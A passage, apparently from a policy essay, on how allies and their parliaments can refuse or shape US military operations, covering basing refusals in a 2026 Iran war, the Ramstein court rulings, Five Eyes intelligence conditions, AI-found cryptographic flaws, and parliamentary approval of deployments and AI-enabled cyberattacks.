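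Parliament learned little more when the foreign secretary, asked about approving targets, mentioned "longstanding operational arrangements". Human Rights Watch (2026) then wrote to the attorney general. It was worried partly because an American strike had hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, reportedly killing 168 civilians, and a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had reportedly blamed outdated target data. As far as it knew, that strike did not involve a British base, but the same mistake by an American crew flying from Fairford would have implicated Britain in an attack it had never approved.

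From the first day, Spain barred American aircraft involved in the war from Rota, Morón and Spanish airspace, and American refuelling planes left for other bases. *Europe pushes back on US military operations* (Irish and Amante, 2026) reported that the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, said the United States could use the bases only for the collective defence of NATO allies. Italy turned away American bombers due to land at Sigonella in Sicily, on the narrower ground that the Americans had neither requested clearance nor consulted Italian commanders. France stopped Israeli planes from carrying American weapons through its airspace. The base at Ramstein in Germany kept refuelling aircraft and moving munitions for the war.

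### How Washington responded to the refusals

Trump reacted loudly, but the practical consequences for Spain were smaller than he threatened. In March he told his treasury secretary to cut off trade with Spain over its low military spending and its stance on the war, but trade continued normally. He gave the order again at a NATO summit in July (Pamuk and Latona, 2026, *Trump orders halt to US trade with Spain over NATO spending, Iran*). Spain has some protection because the European Union negotiates trade as a single bloc. The Spanish government described relations as calm (Xu, 2026, *Spain plays down Trump’s trade embargo threat, saying there is ‘no tension’*).

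Trump also said he would "probably" consider pulling troops out of Italy and Spain, according to Pamuk's *Trump says ‘probably’ when asked if he might pull US troops out* (2026). The day before, he had announced he was looking at troop cuts in Germany, so keeping a base open did not guarantee his goodwill. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) found that by August the United States was making room for more B-52 bombers at Morón. Washington evidently still wanted the base, and it may hope that a future Spanish government will be more willing.

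Refusing protected the Gulf states least. They insisted that they had not let the United States launch attacks on Iran from their territory, and several had tried to talk Washington out of the war. Iran bombed them anyway. An American base can make its host a target even if the host argued against the war and refused to let attacks be launched from its territory.

Hosting the bombers was also risky. In October the United States hurriedly withdrew all 12 of its B-1 bombers from Fairford after new intelligence about an Iranian-backed plot against the base, two American officials said in The Straits Times' *US rushes to withdraw bombers from UK airbase after new threats* (2026). Other officials called the move routine. A Pentagon spokesperson said the bombers could fly from the continental United States to attack anywhere, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Confirms the US Has Withdrawn All Bombers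 From UK Air Base* (2026). If so, the Americans can manage without Fairford, though using it saves them flying time and lets them bomb more often.

### The Ramstein ruling

People who think a host country has allowed American forces to do too much can sue it in its own courts. In 2012 an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family, one of them a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda. Signals between American drones over Yemen and their crews in the United States pass through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. Relatives of the dead men sued Germany, arguing that the right to life in its constitution obliged it to protect them from attacks that relied on the base. A separate suit against the United States failed in 2016, when an American court refused to examine whether the strike was lawful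 because it considered that a political question.

In Germany the family won a partial victory in 2019, when an appeal court in Münster told the German government to make sure that any American use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen complied with international law, as GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) recounts. A higher court overturned the order in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025.

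The constitutional court did recognise that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the laws of war, including for foreigners abroad, which could matter in later cases. Associated Press' *Top German court rejects case over U.S. drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) reported that the mandate becomes a concrete duty to act only if the case has a "sufficient connection" to the German state and there is a serious risk that the other country is systematically breaking international law. The judges left open whether a relay station was a sufficient connection. The family lost because the lower courts' findings had shown no serious risk of systematic violations, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*.

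A future claimant would therefore have to show a pattern of unlawful strikes, and most of the records that might prove one are American and secret. The ruling also removes much of the legal pressure on a German government to investigate whether strikes are unlawful. Jones (2025) notes in *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case* that the judges saw no breach of international law in Germany's failure to monitor the strikes strictly. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported the family, complained in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that nobody disputed Ramstein's central role in the drone missions.

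### When a refusal works

Turkey achieved more by closing American sites in 1975 than by refusing American troops in 2003. Congress had stopped arms sales to Turkey after it used American weapons to invade Cyprus. In July 1975 Turkey suspended work at American installations, including listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo within months and voted to lift it in 1978, and the posts reopened. Congress had other reasons to repair relations with Turkey, which guarded NATO's southern flank. But the listening posts were valuable because of their location, and the United States could not have replaced them with an airfield in Kuwait.

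Pine Gap would be similarly hard to replace. Its dishes must be in view of satellites high above the equator, and it is far enough inland that foreign ships cannot easily eavesdrop on its signals. Australia could probably get more by threatening to close Pine Gap than Spain could by threatening to close Morón, although Australia would also lose intelligence it values if the base closed.

Airfields are easier to replace, and a single willing host may be enough, as Portugal was in 1973. Fix and Bader, in *Europe Has Leverage in the Iran War. It Should Use It*, therefore criticise European governments for closing bases and airspace one at a time in 2026. They would have preferred a joint warning that Europe would give no logistical support to escalation, such as attacks on Iran's power and water systems, unless Washington consulted it first. A joint refusal would have been harder for Washington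 to work around, but it would have required Spain and Germany to agree on a war they saw very differently.

An ally that often refuses also gives the Pentagon a reason to pay for alternatives. After the 1973 airlift, the US Air Force modified its smaller transport planes so they could refuel in the air, which made it less dependent on Lajes. Ships, long-range bombers and spare bases similarly reduce American dependence on any one host.

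To refuse, the host also has to know what the American forces plan to do. Turkey's parliament could vote on 62,000 troops because an army cannot move through a country unnoticed. Thatcher knew which country the F-111s would bomb, but Whitlam could not object to a radio message he did not know about.

### Data centres as host territory

In the drone-factory example, the American model that plans the cyberattack runs in Norway. Norway would have a stronger legal position than Spain has at Rota, because a commercial data centre is private property under Norwegian law and has none of the special rights that treaties give to foreign forces. Norway's parliament could ban data centres from running foreign military attacks.

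A Norwegian refusal would matter much less, though. Lajes mattered because it was in the middle of the Atlantic, but the company could move the computing for the cyberattack to Texas within minutes if it had spare chips there. The Pentagon might never have used the Norwegian site, because its contract rules already require cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves another location.

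Training a frontier model is harder to move. It can occupy many thousands of chips for months, and a company with no spare capacity would have to take chips from other customers to start again elsewhere. Norway might delay a model by objecting while it was being trained there. This would give Norway some influence over when the United States got a new capability, but none over how the United States used it once it had a copy at home.

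The Norwegian government would also struggle to find out what the machines were doing. At Fairford, aviation enthusiasts filmed the bombers taking off, even though screens hid the weapons and most of the aircraft stayed off public flight trackers. Norwegian inspectors outside a data centre could measure only its electricity use and the amount of data going in and out. Neither measurement would show whether the machines were answering a hospital's request or planning how to disable a factory, and encryption would hide the contents of the data. Enforcing the ban would depend on the company's records, which American secrecy rules might stop it from sharing with Norway.

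Australia's formula, "full knowledge and concurrence", would suit a data centre better than Britain's, because the host government approves kinds of use rather than single operations. Under it, Norwegian officials with security clearance would work inside the company or the data centre and examine its records. They might accept translation and network defence, for example, but rule out destructive attacks.

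Without such access, Norway could not prove that it had stayed out of an attack. The Gulf states denied that American bombers had flown from their runways, and Iran attacked them anyway, even though satellites and radar can at least partly check such a claim. If a Norwegian minister denied that a model in Norway had planned the attack on the drone factories, the minister's only evidence would be the company's assurance.

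## Whether intelligence partners have a say in how intelligence is used

An ally that has shared an intercepted message cannot take it back, unlike a host government, which can close a runway to American aircraft at short notice. The Five Eyes countries exchange such material every day, and some of it guides American operations that the other four members might not have chosen. Those four can attach conditions to what they send or stop sending it, but the United States can do the same to them and usually has more to withhold.

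### What the partners agreed to share

In March 1946, Britain and the United States signed a secret agreement, later known as UKUSA, to continue the codebreaking work they had done together during the Second World War. They promised to exchange intercepted foreign messages, decryption methods and translations. The exchange would be "unrestricted on all work undertaken", and neither side could withhold work on a subject unless the other agreed. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined within about ten years. The British and American governments published the early texts in 2010, but the current rules are still largely secret.

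By most published accounts, the Five Eyes members divide intelligence collection by region. Britain concentrates on Europe, Africa and the Middle East, Australia on parts of Asia, New Zealand on the South Pacific and Canada on the Russian north, while the United States collects almost everywhere. This saves the smaller members a great deal of money, but it also makes them depend on their partners for most of what they know about the rest of the world, so they have little to gain by threatening to leave.

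The 1946 agreement gave each side one real veto, over the other's dealings with outside countries on signals intelligence. The wider rule today is originator control, under which a state may not pass on shared intelligence without the consent of the state that supplied it. Canada could therefore stop the United States from giving Canadian intercepts on the drone factories to Poland.

Originator control gives Canada no say over the attack itself. The rule mainly governs who may see the intelligence, and Canada meant the American planners to see it. A right to approve every operation would also be hard to apply, because one plan may draw on thousands of reports from several countries.

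Denmark, which works with American intelligence but is not in the Five Eyes, found that its help had been used in ways it did not intend. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had used its access to internet cables in Denmark to spy on German, French, Swedish and Norwegian politicians, including Angela Merkel. Denmark's military intelligence service had provided the access and apparently learned of the spying from its own internal inquiry.

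AI could make it harder to trace how partners' intelligence is used. A human analyst can list the intercepts behind a report. If an American agency trained a model on the partners' pooled intercepts, Canadian material could influence the model's answers without any label showing that it came from Canada.

### Who hears about a covert action

To approve a covert action, a president must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The intelligence committees of Congress should normally receive the finding before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight members: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. None of these members can veto the operation, though Congress can later refuse to fund it.

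The law deals with allies only as possible contributors to an operation. Each finding must state whether an outside party, such as a foreign government, will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. If Canada were involved, Congress would therefore learn of its role, even if Canada did not know what the operation was.

The attack on the drone factories might not count as covert action. Congress decided in 2018 that secret military operations in cyberspace can count as traditional military activity, which the covert action law exempts. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of the most sensitive of these operations within 48 hours, but it can do so after the attack.

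The Netherlands seems to have helped with a real operation of this kind. American and Israeli agencies reportedly built Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant. In 2024 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that a Dutch engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped get it into the plant. According to the newspaper, the Dutch agencies knew the aim was sabotage but not that the Americans were using a new cyberweapon, and Dutch ministers knew nothing about the operation. The Dutch contribution was valuable, perhaps irreplaceable, but the Dutch could not use it to bargain over the weapon because they did not know the weapon existed.

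### Conditions and assurances

Partners can attach conditions to the intelligence they share. In November 2002 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told the Americans that two British residents, Bisher al-Rawi and Jamil el-Banna, were travelling to the Gambia. It included a standard warning that nobody should act on the information. Gambian officers arrested the men, and the Americans flew them to Afghanistan and then to Guantánamo Bay, where they were held until 2007. Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee concluded that year that the United States had ignored both the condition and the protests that followed. MI5 could enforce its warning only by sharing less in future, which would have hurt Britain too.

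Under British principles in force since 2020, officials must not share intelligence if they know or believe that doing so will lead to torture or unlawful killing. If they see a real risk, they must reduce it, for example by obtaining assurances, or refer the decision to ministers. But the principles concern detainees, so they are poorly suited to intelligence that helps an aircraft or software find its target.

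An assurance is more useful if the ally obtains it before handing anything over. In 2018 Britain agreed to give American prosecutors evidence against Alexanda Kotey and El Shafee Elsheikh, two members of an Islamic State cell that had murdered Western hostages. Britain did not ask for a promise that the two men would not be executed. Elsheikh's mother sued, and in March 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the transfer broke data protection law. That August the US attorney general, William Barr, promised not to seek the death penalty. Britain then sent the evidence, and both men received life sentences in 2022.

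Britain got its way here because the prosecutors badly wanted its evidence, could not easily find it elsewhere and had time to wait. An American court would also have made any broken promise public. When intelligence is shared for a secret attack, the country receiving it rarely has time to wait, and a broken promise rarely becomes public.

Withholding intelligence can also resolve a narrow complaint quickly. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, American officials leaked details of the investigation, and *The New York Times* published photographs of the bomb's remains. British police stopped sharing information about the case with the United States and resumed within about a day, after receiving new assurances. The Americans had no policy reason to defend the leaks, so they could give those assurances easily.

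### The boats in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025, American forces started bombing boats that the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. Britain had for years used its Caribbean territories to help the Americans find such boats, so that the US Coast Guard could stop them, arrest the crews and seize the drugs. Once the bombing began, the same information could get the crews killed. On 11 November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats more than a month earlier, because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. CNN also reported that Canada had told Washington it did not want its intelligence used for the strikes.

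British ministers would not discuss intelligence matters. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false and said that nothing had impeded the operation and that Washington was not asking anyone for help. The strikes continued and had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The United States could manage without British help because it had its own aircraft and drones in the area and by then had also sent an aircraft carrier.

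The dispute did not spread to the rest of the partnership. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and Starmer said Britain had played no part. Four days later British surveillance aircraft and a naval support ship helped the Americans capture a Russian-flagged oil tanker in the North Atlantic, an operation that British ministers considered lawful. It is unclear how long Britain stopped sharing intelligence about the boats, because it never announced the suspension.

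The suspension was purely a local veto. It reduced Britain's responsibility for the killings without preventing them. It may also have done some harm, since the Coast Guard could have used the same intelligence to stop some of the boats without killing anyone.

### When Washington withholds

New Zealand lost much of the military intelligence it received from the United States for about 24 years. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, banned ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. In February 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States responded by cutting off the intelligence, cancelling joint exercises and, in 1986, suspending its treaty commitment to defend New Zealand.

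The cut was incomplete. *Secret Power* (1996), by the journalist Nicky Hager, described how New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept working with its Five Eyes partners. The agency opened a new satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The Americans evidently still wanted what New Zealand collected. Full intelligence cooperation resumed in August 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable.

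New Zealand put its ban into law in 1987 and has never repealed it, so the pressure failed to change the policy. But New Zealand was far from any likely war and could wait for Washington to change its mind.

Ukraine could not stop the United States from withholding intelligence in 2025. After President Trump and President Zelensky argued in the Oval Office on 28 February, the United States paused military aid and then intelligence, and the CIA's director confirmed the intelligence pause on 5 March. According to the *Financial Times*, Washington also used originator control to forbid allies to pass American intelligence to Kyiv. Maxar, an American satellite company, cut off Ukraine's access to images bought through a US government programme.

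The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, about a week after it began, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukrainian troops were then losing ground in Russia's Kursk region. Some blamed the losses on the lack of intelligence, though the Russians had already been advancing. Because the United States had also paused weapons deliveries, it is hard to tell how much the intelligence pause alone affected Zelensky's decision, but together the two pauses got him to agree within days.

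The pause also gave Ukraine and its European supporters a reason to find other sources of intelligence. In January 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, claimed that France now supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. If that is even roughly right, another American threat to withhold intelligence would be weaker. But few allies could replace American signals intelligence so quickly, and replacing a frontier AI model would be harder still.

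### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

In late 2026, American companies' AI models made discoveries that every intelligence agency would want. Governments, banks and messaging apps rely on cryptography to keep data secret and prove who sent it. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. After consulting the companies, the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) notes that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

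Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

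Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

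These official statements don't establish whether Britain knew before the public did. The NCSC published its own advice on 2 December, responding to what it called "today's" American advisory. The quick response and the classified channel make some advance notice likely. But a press office can write a short statement in an afternoon without advance notice, and any notice could have come weeks or only hours ahead.

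There is even less evidence about the other partners. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Australian agencies among those that had called for a faster transition by 3 December. Canada's first detailed advice came on 5 December. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) says that recent AI research "could affect" some types of cryptography and that the centre is monitoring developments closely. An official might have written that after a classified briefing or after only reading the news.

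Some American companies also learned more than the public. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his firm had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic, were affected. This was the most specific warning British citizens got, because Whitehouse was more guarded, as an official bound by originator control would have to be.

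At best, the allies got advance notice. The companies and American officials settled what to publish and when, and there is no public sign that an allied government took part. The American procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws wouldn't have given allies a say, because only US agencies sit on its board. Under originator control, a foreign partner can restrict the release of a flaw that it supplied itself, but these flaws came from American companies. In any case, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the procedure probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

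The timing matters because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. From the day the companies reported the flaws, the US government knew of weaknesses in systems that Danish ministries and Canadian banks may have been using. Soghoian points out that only people with access to secret information can say whether the NSA had already found the flaws itself. There is no evidence that the agency exploited them, and it may not have been able to. But according to a report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, the companies had told the agency that they could plausibly break encryption if they had more computing power. An ally that did not know about the flaws could not protect itself or ask Washington not to use them.

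Allies also need the details to decide how urgently to act. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, now plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027. Britain still advises organisations to move their most important systems by the end of 2030, and Canada by 2031. Replacing a country's cryptography takes longer than replacing a company's, so the later dates may be reasonable. British and Canadian officials can judge that properly only if the Americans have told them which algorithms are weak and how much computing power an attack would need.

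## Whether a say for allied governments is a say for their citizens

If the American president asked the prime ministers of Canada and Norway about the attack on the drone factories before deciding, and listened to them, both would have more influence than Macmillan had over Kennedy's decision to blockade Cuba. A Norwegian voter would gain from this only if she could affect what her prime minister said, or punish the government for it later. She would normally rely on parliament, which can question ministers, refuse them money and remove them. But parliament can do little if it doesn't know that Washington consulted Norway.

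### The double democratic deficit

Born and Hänggi (2005), in *The Use of Force under International Auspices*, argue that military operations by groups of countries have a "double democratic deficit". National parliaments scrutinise foreign and military policy weakly, even in established democracies, and no international parliament makes up for that weakness when governments decide together in NATO or the UN Security Council.

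Some national parliaments have no legal power to approve a mission before it starts. Others have the power but lack the staff to use it well. In the mid-2000s the US Senate's armed services committee had 50 staff and €5.8 million a year, while Denmark's defence committee had three staff and about €33,000, and Norway's had one staff member. The government's own MPs may also be unwilling to use their powers, because a vote on a deployment is often a test of whether the government still has a majority, and they don't want to bring it down.

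Coalitions formed for a single operation give citizens less of a say than NATO does. They have no assembly, and the country that sends the most troops usually sets the terms. Born and Hänggi expect that where the smaller governments have little say, their parliaments will have even less. The loose AI network that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would have no formal international structure, so it would be more like these coalitions than like NATO.

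### The NATO Parliamentary Assembly

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, the nearest thing NATO has to a parliament, began in 1955 as an annual conference. It now brings together 274 members of national parliaments from the 32 allies, according to NATO (2024). Each delegation reflects the balance of parties at home, so opposition politicians take part. Members adopt reports by majority vote, and NATO's secretary general replies to the resolutions they pass in full session.

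The Dutch House of Representatives' *NATO Parliamentary Assembly* page describes the assembly as "not a parliament". The assembly cannot block a NATO operation and controls only its own budget. It is legally separate from NATO, and NTI, an American research organisation, notes that formally recognising it would require changing NATO's founding treaty. According to Lunn, who used to run the assembly's secretariat, most governments welcomed the idea of involving parliamentarians in the 1950s, but all were reluctant to create a permanent body that could oversee them.

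Members do learn things there that they can use at home. If a Danish MP hears from a Canadian colleague that the Canadian government had two weeks' notice of an operation, she can ask her own defence minister when the Danish government heard. A coalition on AI could set up a similar assembly cheaply, but it would help only if some members had useful information to share.

### The bombs Belgium would not confirm

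In 2019 the assembly accidentally gave Belgian voters important information. A draft report for its defence committee named six bases, including Kleine Brogel in Belgium, where the United States stored about 150 nuclear bombs. Host governments generally don't confirm that they have these bombs, and Belgium's policy was to neither confirm nor deny it. Outside researchers had published estimates for years, but the draft gave critics an official-looking document to cite. SpaceWar reported that Samuel Cogolati, a Green member of parliament, demanded "a fully transparent debate".

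That December, with two liberal members absent, a parliamentary committee approved a resolution calling for the bombs' removal and for Belgium to join the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. *Belgium debates phase-out of US nuclear weapons on its soil* (Brzozowski, 2020) cites press reports that the American ambassador was worried and that the embassy approached a number of MPs before the full chamber voted. On 16 January 2020 the chamber rejected the resolution by 74 votes to 66, a result that five members could have reversed by changing sides.

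Theo Francken, a Flemish nationalist, argued that hosting US nuclear weapons helped Belgium's international reputation, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium narrowly rejects removal of US nuclear weapons*. Some members of parliament urged their colleagues not to upset President Trump, Stone (2020) reported in *Belgian parliament nearly expels US nuclear weapons in close-run vote*.

Despite the secrecy, parliament debated the resolution and voted it down. But the policy of silence made it hard for ministers to tell parliament how many bombs there were or on what terms Belgian pilots would drop them. Even if the resolution had passed, the bombs might have stayed. Army Recognition, a trade publication, described an earlier resolution, from 2015, as a request that did not legally bind the government.

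Belgian voters may also have disagreed with the majority in the chamber. In an April 2019 poll, 64% wanted Belgium to sign the ban treaty, which would require it to get rid of the bombs, and 17% were opposed. But the question was about the treaty, and some of those who said yes may not have known that the bombs at Kleine Brogel would have to go.

Belgians could at least hold protests outside a known air base. If their government secretly agreed to let an American model use Belgian intelligence for cyberattacks, outside researchers would have much less evidence to work with.

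### The list German MPs could not read

Under originator control, an American agency can stop an ally from passing on shared intelligence to its own parliament as well as to other governments. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used to search data from an internet hub for the NSA, using "selectors" that the NSA supplied, such as phone numbers and email addresses. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, the German press reported that the NSA was targeting European companies and officials, some of them German. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, opened an inquiry in March 2014 and asked for the list of selectors. The German government sought American permission to hand over the list, did not get it, and withheld the list. Two opposition parties, the Greens and the Left, sued.

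They lost, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) and the reasoning that follows them begin with points in parliament's favour. The inquiry had a right in principle to see the list, and a promise to a foreign state could not by itself override that right, because such promises rank below the constitution. The judges recognised that cooperation between agencies partly separates intelligence gathering from democratic responsibility. They also said the government could not treat the Bundestag as an outsider, because parliament shares responsibility for the state's security and has its own rules for protecting secrets.

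The judges then weighed this right against Germany's need for foreign intelligence. The United States regarded the inquiry as a third party. According to the court, the United States had already taken steps in response to the affair and had announced further consequences if Germany released the list. The judges found it reasonable to fear that Germany would lose information about terrorism and other threats.

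The judges also thought the inquiry had received enough to do its job. A trusted expert had read the list and answered the inquiry's questions, giving statistics and broad categories of target, such as European Union institutions and the staff of European governments. The judges accepted that this did not satisfy the inquiry's right to see the list, but thought it meant the government had not completely excluded parliament. They considered the targets' names more a matter of general political interest than something the inquiry needed.

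The point about names is doubtful, because a member might well need to know whose telephone a selector identified to decide whether German officials should have refused it. In DW's *Court rules out access to NSA's 'selectors' list*, Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the inquiry, complained that much of the BND's illegal conduct would "remain in the dark". In *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*, von Achenbach and Nešković (2016) accused the court of diminishing parliament. A separate request from the G 10 committee, which oversees surveillance, failed on technical grounds, according to the Associated Press's *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016).

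The German government's fear was plausible, since Washington has cut off intelligence to partners before and since. But under the court's reasoning, the more an ally depends on American intelligence, the stronger its government's case for keeping American secrets from its own parliament. Dependence on American AI models could strengthen that case further.

### The missiles an American president could fire

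The same court had accepted a much larger transfer of power in 1984. The case concerned the American missiles that West Germans were protesting against when Risse began his research. The American president would authorise their use, after consulting the allies if time allowed, and West Germany had no veto. The Greens argued that the government needed an act of parliament to agree to host them.

Seven of the eight judges disagreed, for reasons given in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) and the full text. The constitution requires parliament to approve political treaties, but they held that the government's consent was a unilateral declaration, not a treaty. They did think West Germany had given up a sovereign power, which also requires a law. But in their view it had given that power to NATO, with the president acting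 as "a special organ of NATO", and the Bundestag had passed the necessary law when it voted to join in 1955. NATO's treaty does not specify who may fire missiles from Germany, but the judges thought its wording had to be loose because weapons and threats change too quickly for a treaty to list them.

They also denied that the arrangement was undemocratic. An elected parliament chooses the chancellor, so the government has democratic authority of its own. It can also react to foreign events faster than parliament can. Members who opposed the missiles could ask questions, refuse funding or elect a new chancellor. The Bundestag had debated the missiles several times and approved them in November 1983.

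The dissenting judge, Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz, objected that his colleagues had turned a 1955 vote into permission, with no time limit, for weapons nobody could then have imagined. He added that electing a new chancellor would not cancel the consent under international law, and that parliament should not have to bring down a government to object to one decision. The November 1983 vote makes the result easier to defend, but the majority's reasoning did not depend on it, so a later government could rely on the ruling without holding a vote.

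The ruling still mattered forty years later, when the American and German governments announced in July 2024 that the United States would station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026. *Die Stationierung von US-amerikanischen weitreichenden Waffensystemen in Deutschland* (2024), a briefing by the Bundestag's research service, concluded that the laws of 1955 probably covered these missiles too. A German government might make the same argument for an agreement on military AI, if it could present the agreement as NATO business.

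Individual citizens have not done better in court. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2018) declined to hear a complaint from a woman who lived near the American nuclear bombs at Büchel. It found that she had not adequately shown a breach of her basic rights, and that rules of international law addressed only to states gave her no rights of her own.

### Dahl on rule by guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought that nuclear weapons had already put some of the most important public decisions beyond democratic control. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he contrasted democracy with guardianship, the idea that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule because ordinary people are not competent to. Plato gave the classic defence of guardianship. Nuclear strategy seems suited to it because the subject is secret and technical, and mistakes could be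 catastrophic.

Dahl replied that such decisions need moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that experts have no special claim to moral judgement. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but deciding whether to risk those deaths to defend West Berlin takes moral judgement. Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay virtuous once nobody could remove them. He accepted that citizens must delegate many decisions to specialists, but he thought that citizens who could not take the authority back had given it up rather than delegated it.

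In the drone-factory example, the engineers who built the model may be the best judges of whether its plan would work, but they have no special insight into whether Norwegians should risk retaliation for it.

The Bundestag could dismiss the government, so the German judges were not defending guardianship. But Dahl's test is stricter than theirs. A new chancellor could have asked Washington to withdraw the missiles, but would have had no power to stop an American president from firing them in the meantime.

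An international parliament would be one way to take back some of that authority, but Dahl had little hope of it. Born and Hänggi quote his 1998 argument that if the European Union was so hard to govern democratically, other international bodies would be even harder. The task would therefore fall mainly to national parliaments.

### The defence of leaving it to governments

Voters can punish a leader for the results of a decision they had no part in making. Spain's prime minister, José María Aznar, supported the invasion of Iraq although polls showed that the great majority of Spaniards opposed it. In March 2004, three days after Islamist bombers killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid, his party lost an election it had expected to win. The war continued, but the new government brought Spain's troops home within weeks.

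Parliaments also approve treaties and budgets. Born and Hänggi note that the US Congress stopped paying for American troops in Somalia after some of them died in 1993. And some secrecy protects the public. If Norway's parliament debated the attack on the drone factories in advance, the hostile state could disconnect its computers and perhaps work out how Canada had intercepted its messages.

Giving parliament a vote can also produce worse decisions. Hungary used to require a two-thirds parliamentary majority to send any troops abroad. This gave the opposition real influence, but members sometimes voted according to unrelated domestic quarrels. In 2003, after pressure from NATO, Hungary let the government decide on NATO operations without a parliamentary vote.

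These arguments work well for ordinary military missions, where soldiers leave home, cost money and sometimes die, but less well for a cyberattack run from Texas. Norway would pay little or nothing for the attack, so a budget vote would have no effect, and if nobody discovered who was responsible, there would be no visible result to punish the government for. The need for secrecy is a strong reason to hide the plan before the attack, but a much weaker reason to hide, a year later, that the Norwegian government agreed to it.

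### Where parliament must approve a deployment

Born and Hänggi compared 16 members of NATO or the European Union as they stood in 2004. The table below omits Hungary because its rules had just changed and depended on the kind of mission.

| Parliament's power before troops went abroad on peace operations, 2004 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Had to approve the deployment and its details, including the rules for using force | Denmark, Germany, Netherlands |
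| Had to approve the deployment and some of its details | Czech Republic, Sweden |
| Had to approve the deployment only | Italy, Norway |
| Did not have to approve it | Belgium, Canada, France, Poland, Portugal, Spain, UK, US |

Some countries have since tightened their rules. Spain passed a law in 2005 that requires parliament's approval for most missions abroad, and since 2008 the French parliament has had to approve any operation that lasts longer than four months.

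Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's approval, in principle beforehand, for any deployment of armed forces (German History in Documents and Images, *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*, 1994). In an emergency the government may send troops first, but it must then go to parliament at once and recall them if parliament asks, according to a later ruling excerpted in the journal Blätter.

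A parliament that votes on whether to go to war may still approve it. In March 2003 the Danish parliament, one of the most powerful in the table, agreed by 61 votes to 50 to join the invasion of Iraq. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, could have joined without a vote but kept his country out. Because of the vote, though, the Danish government had to defend its choice in public before it acted, and every member's vote was on record at the next election.

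A parliamentary vote in an allied country occasionally affects what the United States does. In August 2013 President Obama was close to bombing Syria for using chemical weapons, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to join him. The House of Commons voted against it by 285 to 272. Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress first, later citing the British vote as one of his reasons. The strikes never took place, because Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Like Turkey's vote in 2003, the British vote came before the operation and concerned something the Americans wanted. British law did not require the vote, though, and in April 2018 Theresa May joined American strikes on Syria without asking the Commons.

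Almost all of these rules apply to sending troops. The Bundestag must approve a deployment of German soldiers, but by the reasoning of the 1984 ruling it need not approve American missiles on German soil. In the drone-factory example, neither Canada nor Norway sends anyone abroad. Norway's parliament might therefore vote on sending fifty soldiers to guard an airport but not on helping to disable another country's factories. It could close this gap by passing a law that requires its approval for Norwegian help with destructive cyberattacks as a category, even if not for each attack.

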